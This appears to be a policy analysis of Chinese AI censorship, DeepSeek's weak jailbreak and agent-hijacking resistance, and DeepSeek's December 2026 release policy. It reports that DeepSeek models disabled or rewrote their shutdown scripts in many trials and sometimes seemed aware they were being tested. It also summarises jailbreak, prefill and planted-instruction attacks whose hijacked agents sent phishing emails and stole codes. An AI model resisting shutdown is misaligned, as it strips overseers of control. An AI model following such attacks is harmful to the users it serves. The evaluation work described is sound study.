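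Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally. The version on Alibaba's website was much stricter, though Naseh and colleagues give no figures for it. The comparison with R1 exaggerates the difference between the companies, because the researchers chose questions that R1 had failed to answer. Even so, Alibaba seems to have met its obligations mostly with filters on the hosted service, while DeepSeek trained the censorship into the model it gave away.

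The national standard gives developers a reason to do what DeepSeek did. It defines model-generated content as what the model outputs before any further processing. Read literally, this definition prevents a developer from reaching the 90 percent mark by adding a filter to a model that fails without one. But it can't fully explain R1, because DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, before regulators issued the final standard. Alibaba's approach was evidently possible at about the same time.

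The standard also requires providers of services that run models on users' own devices to include a keyword filter and update it whenever the device goes online. Model weights that anyone can download come with no such filter, so this requirement seems to concern products that a company still controls.

### Why the censorship travels with the weights

R1 can answer most of the questions it censors. Naseh and colleagues recovered full answers to 97.86 percent of them by adding the opening words of R1's usual reasoning to the prompt, sometimes several times, so gaps in its Chinese training data are unlikely to explain most of the censorship. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13 percent of the same questions, which suggests that DeepSeek added much of the censorship later. The training data may still explain some of the slant in R1's answers.

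The six smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 censored no more than 0.3 percent of the questions. DeepSeek made them by training other developers' open models on R1's outputs, a process called distillation. Their release is evidence against another possible explanation, that DeepSeek censored R1's weights out of caution in case officials held it responsible for what people did with them, because a company with that worry would be very unlikely to publish six sets of almost uncensored weights.

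The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek trained one main model for every market. The hosted service in China needed a censored model, and a second version would have cost extra, though probably not a prohibitive amount. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics, and its version showed none of the censorship patterns the researchers looked for. The retraining may have reduced accuracy, since an AI judge preferred the original R1's uncensored answers in 58 percent of 600 comparisons.

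On this evidence, the law caused the censorship, but DeepSeek chose to extend it to users abroad, or at least chose not to do the work needed to prevent that. Evidence that officials had privately told the company to censor the weights would change this judgement.

Tests in English raise the same issue, since most people who use a Chinese model in English are probably outside mainland China. Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap between requests set in China and abroad when they wrote in English than when they wrote in Chinese. This is partly because the models more often dodged requests in Chinese instead of openly refusing. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) reports that DeepSeek passed five of ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese but only one in English. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, suspects deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ten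 questions are too few to support that conclusion, especially as Ko did most of the scoring and a pass required the model to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty. But the results suggest that these developers' political censorship extends beyond the language of the people the Measures cover.

### Side effects on safety

Training a model to censor can change behaviour that has nothing to do with politics. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 was more likely to write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. The simpler explanation is that this was an accident of training, though DeepSeek could have done it on purpose.

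An experiment by Naseh and colleagues makes such an accident more plausible. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples of reasoning and 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other political subjects too. It also skipped its reasoning more often on questions about biology, chemistry and physics. Its scores on standard mathematics and science tests barely fell, so a developer that checked only those scores might not notice the changes. The experiment did not test the security of code.

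A model that refuses often can still be easy to misuse. Liu and colleagues ran an automated attack on a separate set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, rewording each refused request up to 64 times. In English, the attack got answers to 74.5 percent of the requests that the Chinese models had refused at first. Claude and Gemini refused fairly often and were much more resistant to the attack. These results are preliminary.

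Cui and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they tested compliance with Chinese rules. They told models to adopt a dangerous persona and then forbade them to refuse. Compliance fell from 97.0 to 90.6 percent among Chinese models and from 88.6 to 61.4 percent among the others. Two fixed instructions are a much weaker attack than a search that adapts to each refusal, and the test covered content rules that the Chinese models' developers have to satisfy. Both results would make sense if those developers had trained their models to pass regulators' tests and had worked less on resisting a determined attacker.

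None of these studies measured whether censorship takes staff or computing power away from other safety work. Some of the required work should help with safety more generally, because the standard also requires developers to check their models for hidden backdoors and monitor for malicious inputs. Developers could use the same question banks and refusal training against requests for weapon instructions. Chinese developers evidently know how to make a model refuse, so it is harder to blame censorship law for DeepSeek's weak refusal of dangerous requests.

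### The objection that every developer shapes political answers

Western models are not politically neutral either. Buyl and colleagues found significant differences among American models on progressive values. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) compared how often models refused questions about political figures. Chinese models refused more often when the figure was Chinese, and two Russian models refused very often in Russian. But the app version of Google's Gemini also refused clearly more often than most models because of its safety filters. In Liu and colleagues' study, American models refused 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy.

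Researchers can also build a Western baseline into their methods. Naseh and colleagues removed any question that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful and attributed those refusals to widely shared safety norms. This sensibly excluded requests for dangerous help, but it also meant their method could not detect political censorship that American and Chinese models share. Pan and Xu asked only about Chinese politics, so the low refusal rates they found for American models are weak evidence of how those models handle subjects that are sensitive in the United States.

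The objection is a good reason to study the politics of every developer's models, but the cases are not equivalent. Google is free to relax Gemini's filters, so they are evidence of Google's priorities. DeepSeek cannot decide on its own to let its Chinese service discuss Tiananmen freely, so that restriction is mainly evidence of the law. But no published Chinese rule clearly requires DeepSeek's model to refuse to help with a petition in an invented town, or to recite the official position on Taiwan to someone running it on a laptop in Brazil. When it does either, DeepSeek should have to account for it, just as Google does for its filters.

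## DeepSeek's weak refusal of dangerous requests

DeepSeek's models avoid many political subjects but have often given dangerous help to people who used a jailbreak. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on the model, and it complied with all of them. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, noted that the same model changed the subject when people asked about Tiananmen Square.

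Some American models were also weak at refusing dangerous requests at the time. When Cisco ran the same test on several of them, the attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and 86 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 26 percent on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm*. Some American developers have since made their models much harder to jailbreak, but DeepSeek's were still easy to jailbreak more than a year later.

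### The American evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

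CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one task, DeepSeek's R1 tried to send two-factor security codes 37 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for American models. A hijacked agent harms the customer using it, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to prevent hijacking even if it gave little weight to public safety.

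CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, without any filters that DeepSeek might add on its own servers. Ticong describes all the models as running locally, but the weights of GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not public. CAISI must have used a hosted service for those two, where filters may have improved their results. The fairest comparison is therefore with gpt-oss, whose weights can also be downloaded.

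### Later tests

FAR.AI tested the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but three jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

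Someone had already shared one of the three jailbreaks on social media for an earlier model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. Trying known attacks on a new model is one of the easiest safety tests. Either DeepSeek didn't run this test, or it did and released the model anyway. The success of this old jailbreak is therefore better evidence about DeepSeek's priorities than the high success rates are.

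More recent tests mostly concern agents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November paper introducing a family of open models, compares models on 194 malicious requests to agents. DeepSeek's smaller V4-Flash fully refused 58.8 percent, Moonshot's Kimi K3 69.6 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 71.6 percent. K2-Horizon itself refused 58.2 percent, slightly less than V4-Flash.

In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaved more safely than earlier V4 models in several tests. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model still disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of trials when warned that shutdown was imminent. That fell to 2 percent when testers told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun studied what the agent does on its own, so the improvement doesn't show that jailbreaks have become harder. All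 of these tests predate the release policy DeepSeek published in December 2026.

### CAISI's interest in the result

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls against China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's 2025 evaluation as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the evaluation would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites CAISI's findings in arguing that the US should act to "degrade China's AI developers".

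An agency in this position could choose flattering comparisons and so mislead without falsifying anything. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, compares the safeguards of Chinese models running without extra filters with those of American models with their filters on. CAISI discloses this and warns that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. The set-up is realistic for someone who downloads the weights, but it provides little evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

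CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 assessment is also partly favourable.

Researchers with no stake in American policy support CAISI's main finding about jailbreaks. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Beihang University in Beijing and the Chinese security company 360, reports that under jailbreaks DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe answers 95 to 100 percent of the time in many categories. R1's rates were generally 80 to 95 percent. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* says that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 in Concordia AI's first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025.

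CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025. It rated two as high risk and nine as medium. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results, so they can't confirm anything about DeepSeek in particular.

The hijacking result has less outside support. In a public contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. CAISI analysed the results with the UK AI Security Institute and the company Gray Swan. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once, that some failed far more often than others, and that more capable models were not reliably safer. In the *K2-Horizon* comparison, V4-Flash fully refused planted instructions in only 15 percent of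 40 cases, the same rate as Kimi K3. DeepSeek's agents seem easy to hijack, but neither result confirms the factor of 12.

### Whether Chinese law discourages refusal

Chinese law doesn't forbid a model to refuse requests for weapon instructions or malware. The content rules give developers a reason to refuse them, since the national standard lists promoting terrorism and violence among its risks. A model could also refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and stay within the standard's limit on unnecessary refusals.

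The law does little, however, to make developers protect their models against a determined attacker. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who studies AI governance, told an interviewer that frontier regulation in China doesn't require regular red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weaknesses) and relies mainly on researchers' ethics and "timely reporting to the government", as quoted by ChinAI. V4-Pro's record again suggests that DeepSeek trained it to refuse direct questions and did little beyond that. The rules may explain why DeepSeek did that much, but they don't prevent it from doing more.

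The apparent contrast between strict censorship and lax safety also depends partly on how researchers test for each. They usually ask political questions directly but use jailbreaks for dangerous requests. V4-Pro refused every time FAR.AI asked it directly for dangerous help. Naseh and colleagues showed that the right prompts can also overcome R1's political refusals. In English, Liu and colleagues' attack on political refusals overcame 87.5 percent of refusals by DeepSeek's model and 81.4 percent by GPT-4o.

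Political refusals may also be easier to train. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), Chinese models that refused to discuss Tiananmen did so however mildly the researchers phrased the question, while Phi-4, an American model, refused more often as requests became more extreme. A developer can list forbidden topics, but a request for help with a weapon can look like a question about chemistry, fiction or farming, so the model has to infer what the user wants. The study is small, and some large differences between models shrank or disappeared when the researchers used 32 prompts instead of 8.

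### Open weights

Open weights can't explain the gap in the American evaluation, because gpt-oss is open-weight too. CAISI's public summary gives only the 8 percent average for American models. If all four models count equally in that average, gpt-oss responded to at most 32 percent of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused everything. Ticong reports a range of 5 to 12 percent for the American models, which suggests that the rate for gpt-oss was well below 32 percent.

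FAR.AI's test supports the same conclusion, since Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official API, where the company can add its own filters. DeepSeek already filters some political material there. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) put financial questions to three earlier DeepSeek models through the company's own service. All three refused the same five questions about the state-owned company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's service refused 20 questions that Kimi K2.6 answered when another company hosted it. DeepSeek can evidently block requests on its servers, and it could have blocked a publicly known jailbreak the same way.

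Open release may still weaken a developer's motive to build expensive safeguards, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. A company that skips them for this reason is judging that they aren't worth the expense, and OpenAI made a different judgement with its open-weight gpt-oss models.

### Other Chinese developers

The most useful comparison here is between models subject to the same law. Ying and colleagues wrote 3,100 test prompts based on the 2024 document that became China's national standard, and gave them to seven Chinese models. The table shows the percentage of answers they judged unsafe when the prompts were in Chinese and used no jailbreak.

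| Model | Developer | Core socialist values | Discrimination | Commercial misconduct | Violations of others' rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Alibaba | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Hunyuan | Tencent | 2.0 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Moonshot-v1 | Moonshot | 2.5 | 14.3 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 4.5 | 14.1 | 12.4 | 6.1 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 7.9 | 26.3 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 14.8 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 19.7 |
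| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 21.8 | 36.2 | 25.6 | 22.6 |

Jailbreaks widened the differences. Hunyuan gave unsafe answers only 1.9 percent of the time on average, while V3 almost always gave them in many categories. Tencent and DeepSeek answer to the same regulator, so Chinese law evidently allows a developer to resist these attacks. Tencent offered Hunyuan as a hosted service, and server filters may have prevented some unsafe answers, but DeepSeek could have used such filters too.

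Alibaba had both the safest and the least safe model in the table, so a company's general attitude to safety can't explain all the results either. QwQ-32B and R1 are reasoning models that show their reasoning, and Ying and colleagues think this gives attackers more to exploit. Visible reasoning can't account for V3, which is not a reasoning model and did worse than R1 under jailbreaks. Ying and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek neglected safety when developing V3's cheap training method, but they didn't test this.

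The differences persisted in 2026. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, and the model refused most malicious cyber requests even under a public jailbreak. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working software exploits. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

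In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's experts graded companies on current harms. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba a C-minus, DeepSeek a D-minus, and xAI and Mistral failing grades. DeepSeek therefore did worse on this measure than two rivals that are also subject to Chinese law, but better than two Western companies.

### The language of the test

DeepSeek's models are safer in Chinese than in English. Across the four categories in the table, R1 gave unsafe answers to an average of 22.5 percent of the Chinese prompts and about 62 percent of the same prompts in English. V3 averaged 9 percent in Chinese and 13 percent in English. Liu and colleagues' attacks on DeepSeek succeeded 57.6 percent of the time in Chinese and 87.5 percent in English. Testing only in English therefore understates DeepSeek's safety effort.

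R1 was much safer in Chinese, the language that matters most to the regulator, which is also evidence that the rules drove the safety work more than the company's own concern about harm did. Similarly, CAISI found that political censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavy in Chinese and relatively light in English. But R1's gap could also be an accident of training data, since DeepSeek may have had more safety examples in Chinese.

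V3 failed almost completely in both languages when jailbroken, so the language of the test doesn't explain DeepSeek's poor record under jailbreaks. DeepSeek's models also failed on some direct questions in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) gives examples in which V3 suggested bribing officials and neither V3 nor R1 recognised the promotion of extremism, though an older Alibaba model did. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

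A newer benchmark may eventually give a better answer. In *Beyond English and Evasion*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Gao (2026) collected 1,897 Chinese prompts disguised in ways common on the Chinese internet, such as with slang and wordplay. They argue that safety training designed around English often misses these disguises. If so, the usual tests may overestimate how safe every developer's models are in Chinese. The researchers have not yet tested any models on the prompts.

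### Whether censorship crowds out other safety work

In the table, the correlation between a model's score on core socialist values and its average in the other three categories is about 0.9. Hunyuan and Qwen-Max did well in every category, while R1 and QwQ-32B did badly in every category. If work on political content took resources from other safety work, and did so more at some companies than at others, the correlation should be negative.

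The comparison is limited because it covers only seven models and the core-values category isn't purely political. It also wouldn't reveal a burden that fell equally on every Chinese developer, but such a burden couldn't explain why DeepSeek did worse than Tencent.

### American chip controls

American export controls could have weakened DeepSeek's safety work indirectly. A company short of chips has to train cheaply, and Ying and colleagues suspect that cheap training weakened V3's safety. ITPro reports that Cisco's researchers also suspected DeepSeek's training methods, but adds that no direct evidence connects those methods to the failures.

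Several facts suggest that limited access to chips is not the main explanation. DeepSeek had enough computing power to build V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by May 2026, and checking it against a known jailbreak would have taken a tiny fraction of that power. Z.ai faces the same American controls and had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet GLM-5.2 resists attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. Ticong reports that Huawei, which is also subject to American chip restrictions, worked with Zhejiang University on a modified R1. Huawei's claim that this version blocks nearly all common threats is its own, but it suggests that developers in China could improve R1 with the chips available there.

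How much the controls restrict Chinese developers is also uncertain. CNAS alleges that these developers get around them with smuggled chips and overseas data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at remote access to such data centres. Comparing Chinese models released before and after the rule starts to restrict access could help test whether scarce computing power limits safety work. If it does, the later models should be easier to jailbreak relative to their abilities.

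DeepSeek has done little to show that a lack of chips or any other constraint explains its weak refusals. It did not immediately respond when Fortune asked about Cisco's results in 2025, or when Reuters asked about Fangcun's in 2026. An account of how it divides its chips and staff between safety and other work would be the best evidence that it lacked the resources to do better. Without one, the better results of other Chinese developers and the old jailbreak that still worked on V4-Pro suggest that the weak refusals are mostly DeepSeek's choice.

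## What Chinese developers publish about safety, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

Chinese developers seldom publish safety results for the models they release. In October 2026 the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express. Nine models, or 1.1 percent, had a result available by launch.

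SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, from tests of areas such as harmful output, jailbreak resistance, privacy or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had trained or tested a model for safety. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. For the remaining 13, the developer had apparently disclosed something about safety, but no result that met this definition.

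The 3.6 percent figure depends heavily on which models are counted. Nine companies can't have launched 857 flagship models in under six years, so the total must include many minor versions, some of them older than ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but a count of every small model that Google or Meta has released since 2021 might also produce a low percentage. The figure is therefore a poor basis for comparing the two countries.

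SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of its dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is more useful because it is about the strongest models, so minor releases can't distort it.

A developer may also run safety tests without publishing the results. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks'* reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks. The company published nothing about the tests, and their scope and timing remained unknown. The documentation for DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released that December, did not mention safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said that skipping such tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but acknowledged that outsiders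 could not know whether DeepSeek had skipped them.

### Why a developer might stay silent

Chinese law requires a lot of testing but little publication. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, says developers must run a battery of tests and submit the results, which takes many working hours. The vast majority of that work concerns political and social content. So the companies in SemiAnalysis's count have probably given officials many test results that the public never sees, few of them about weapons or loss of control.

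No binding rule has filled that gap. China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the article sets out what the government will do, such as improving ethics guidelines and risk monitoring, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. SemiAnalysis concluded that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users. Under those rules, a developer doesn't have to assess a model's risks, or publish an assessment, just because the model is unusually capable.

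Bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China publish the most detailed official guidance on frontier risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought version 2.0, released in 2025, might preview technical standards and possibly regulations. Version 3.0, released in September 2026, includes among its risks models that obtain system permissions without authorisation, deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do. Like version 2.0, it imposes no duties linked to a model's capability.

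Chinese developers had no legal duty to publish about safety, so they could stay silent, but that doesn't explain why they chose to. American developers were also legally free to decide for years, and some of them published.

Officials may have discouraged disclosure without banning it. Chang and Hsiao report in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* that Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. A developer that announced its model could help someone make a pathogen might embarrass the officials who had allowed the model's launch. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium expects the government to withhold information after a major AI incident, judging by its conduct over COVID-19. Her forecast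 concerns an emergency, so it is only indirect evidence about the disclosure of routine test results.

Some written rules also limit what a developer can reveal. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also restrict publishing flaws before a fix exists and sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations. If a developer tested a model by letting it search real software for flaws, these rules could stop the developer from describing what the model found. State-secrets law also limits disclosure, and is broader and vaguer than the vulnerability rules.

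Neither set of rules plainly forbids a developer from publishing an overall score, which need not reveal any particular flaw. Moonshot published such a score for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, and the model scored 81 percent on an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Secrecy rules may explain why Chinese developers leave out details, but Moonshot's example makes it harder to blame those rules when a developer publishes no figures.

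The remaining explanation is low priority. Once a company has run a test, publishing the result takes little effort, though it may cause embarrassment or political trouble. In September 2025, the same month as the report about its secret tests, DeepSeek published *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, which explained how it trains its models and warned users about false answers and misuse. Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document appeared as Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. So DeepSeek published safety information when officials were paying attention, but left out the tests of extreme risks. The omission could reflect either the company's priorities or its sense of which subjects were safe to raise.

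### What Chinese companies promised

DeepSeek was one of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese AI safety commitments of December 2024. According to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), the companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about the models' capabilities and limitations, and set up internal structures to keep frontier systems secure. The wording resembles that of the Seoul Commitments, which developers from several countries signed at an international summit in May 2024.

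These promises weaken the claim that Chinese companies were not allowed to be open. Officials who opposed all disclosure would hardly have tolerated a prominent domestic pledge of transparency. But a company could keep a promise to be open about "limitations" by warning that its chatbot makes mistakes, without publishing anything about weapons. A year after signing, DeepSeek released V3.2 without mentioning any safety tests.

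Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul Commitments in 2024. Chinese law evidently allowed a developer to make these promises to an international audience, and the other Chinese developers either chose not to or were not invited. The signature is weak evidence that Z.ai cared more about safety, because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and Z.ai still had none in June 2026.

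Z.ai's later conduct is better evidence. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, the company carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. It did this before the government proposed the export ban, and while DeepSeek still had no published policy on when to release weights.

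Until that summer, however, the leading Chinese developers were much alike in not publishing frontier tests. This similarity was some evidence of a constraint, perhaps an unwritten official preference, though nobody had identified a rule against publishing. It could also have been habit, since no company compared badly with its domestic rivals.

### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page document called "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary". It sets conditions for releasing future models and covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation such as mass deception, and loss of human control. Loss of control includes a model copying or improving itself without permission.

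In each area of risk, DeepSeek will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model then available and with the leading closed models. It will compare them separately by area because a model that is mediocre overall could still be unusually good at hacking, for example. The comparison places the model in one of three tiers, which *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describe as follows.

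| Tier | The model's ability in an area of risk | What DeepSeek must do before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Follow its standard procedures |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analyse the model against its red lines, reduce the risks, test without filters, consider a phased release and get the ethics committee's approval |
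| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Document a sufficient safety margin below its red lines and get the ethics committee's approval |

In DeepSeek's policy, a red line is a level of risk that the company says it will not accept. If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin for an L3 model, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It could still offer the model through its website and programming interface, because the policy requires a separate approval for each form of release.

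Before releasing weights, DeepSeek will also test the model without the filters that run on its servers. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that people could run a downloaded copy without those filters. Even this test may underestimate what a determined user could get from the model by retraining it.

The ethics committee will have at least seven members. They may include outside experts, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. DeepSeek also says its safety evaluation teams will be independent of the teams that manage releases. These arrangements could make it harder for staff with a launch deadline to overrule the testers. But both arrangements are internal, and the policy gives no outside body the power to stop a release.

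The tiers rate a model relative to its competitors rather than against a fixed level of danger. If another company released an open-weight model that could carry out a serious cyberattack, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be L1 for cyberattacks, though it would have been L2 before that release. This is presumably because a weaker model adds little to what attackers already have. Releases by the least careful developer of open-weight models could therefore determine when DeepSeek's extra checks begin.

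DeepSeek's models may also rarely reach the strictest tier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, August 2026) put the leading Chinese open models roughly six months behind the leading American ones. If that gap persists, most DeepSeek models will be L1 or L2, however dangerous they become in absolute terms.

Much of the evidence behind DeepSeek's decisions to publish models will stay private, so outsiders will be able to learn that it considered a model safe enough, but perhaps not how close the decision was. DeepSeek promises to release a statement with each future model listing the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but does not promise to publish the full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin. The published document is only a summary. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), the red lines have no fixed numerical limits and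 rest mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international debate.

### Concordia's shutdown test

About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The evaluation found that the model had a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers. In one test, though, the model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down. It did so 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

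The filters therefore prevented about 70 percent of these attempts, which is a concrete reason for the policy's rule about testing without them. For the same reason, a single figure for "DeepSeek's safety" is misleading unless the tester explains how people were expected to run the model.

DeepSeek paid Concordia for the evaluation and promised not to change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. An evaluator that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient with a client. Concordia also helped write a framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek's policy uses, so it was not a complete outsider. However, it published a result unfavourable to DeepSeek. Fangcun AI, which took no money or special access from DeepSeek, had already found that another DeepSeek model often disabled its shutdown software. Fangcun warned, according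 to The Straits Times, that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so either group's results may differ from how the models behave in ordinary use.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia's test, so the test and the policy look like two parts of the same change, and the result can't be treated as an outside event that forced the company to write a policy. DeepSeek must have hired Concordia before it knew the result, and a company is unlikely to draft a 12-page policy and set up a committee in a week.

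Concordia also found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version, according to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), though the researchers warned that skilled attackers could get around the improvements. At least some of DeepSeek's safety work therefore came before several of the events that might explain the December policy.

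### What might have moved DeepSeek

DeepSeek seems to have changed its position quickly. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that openness was an unshakeable principle and that the company would open even its strongest models. The December policy still commits DeepSeek to open weights in general but allows exceptions. АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) takes Liang's remarks from Russian retellings, so the exact words are uncertain.

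European law is one possible reason. In August the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's duties on developers of the most capable models, including foreign companies that offer them in the EU. DeepSeek's policy uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its four areas closely match the four in the EU's code of practice for such models, although the European list adds radiological and nuclear harm. But DeepSeek could have found the same categories in China, in Concordia's evaluation, which covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The shared terms show that DeepSeek was following an international discussion, but they don't show that it wrote the policy for fear of a European fine.

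In early September, China's AI regulator also drew attention to loss of control and biological risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Version 3.0 of the governance framework, published later that month, warned that the most powerful models could resist shutdown. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reported that the government might introduce "tiered governance" of open weights. Less than three months later, DeepSeek published a policy with three tiers. The company may have wanted to show that it could manage the problem itself, or to influence the tiers officials would choose.

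Talks between the United States and China seem a weaker explanation. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the two governments discussed setting up a dialogue on AI. Before a regional summit in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would share methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither government mentioned these talks in its statement after the summit. If the talks influenced DeepSeek, they probably did so through expectations, since they created no known obligations for companies.

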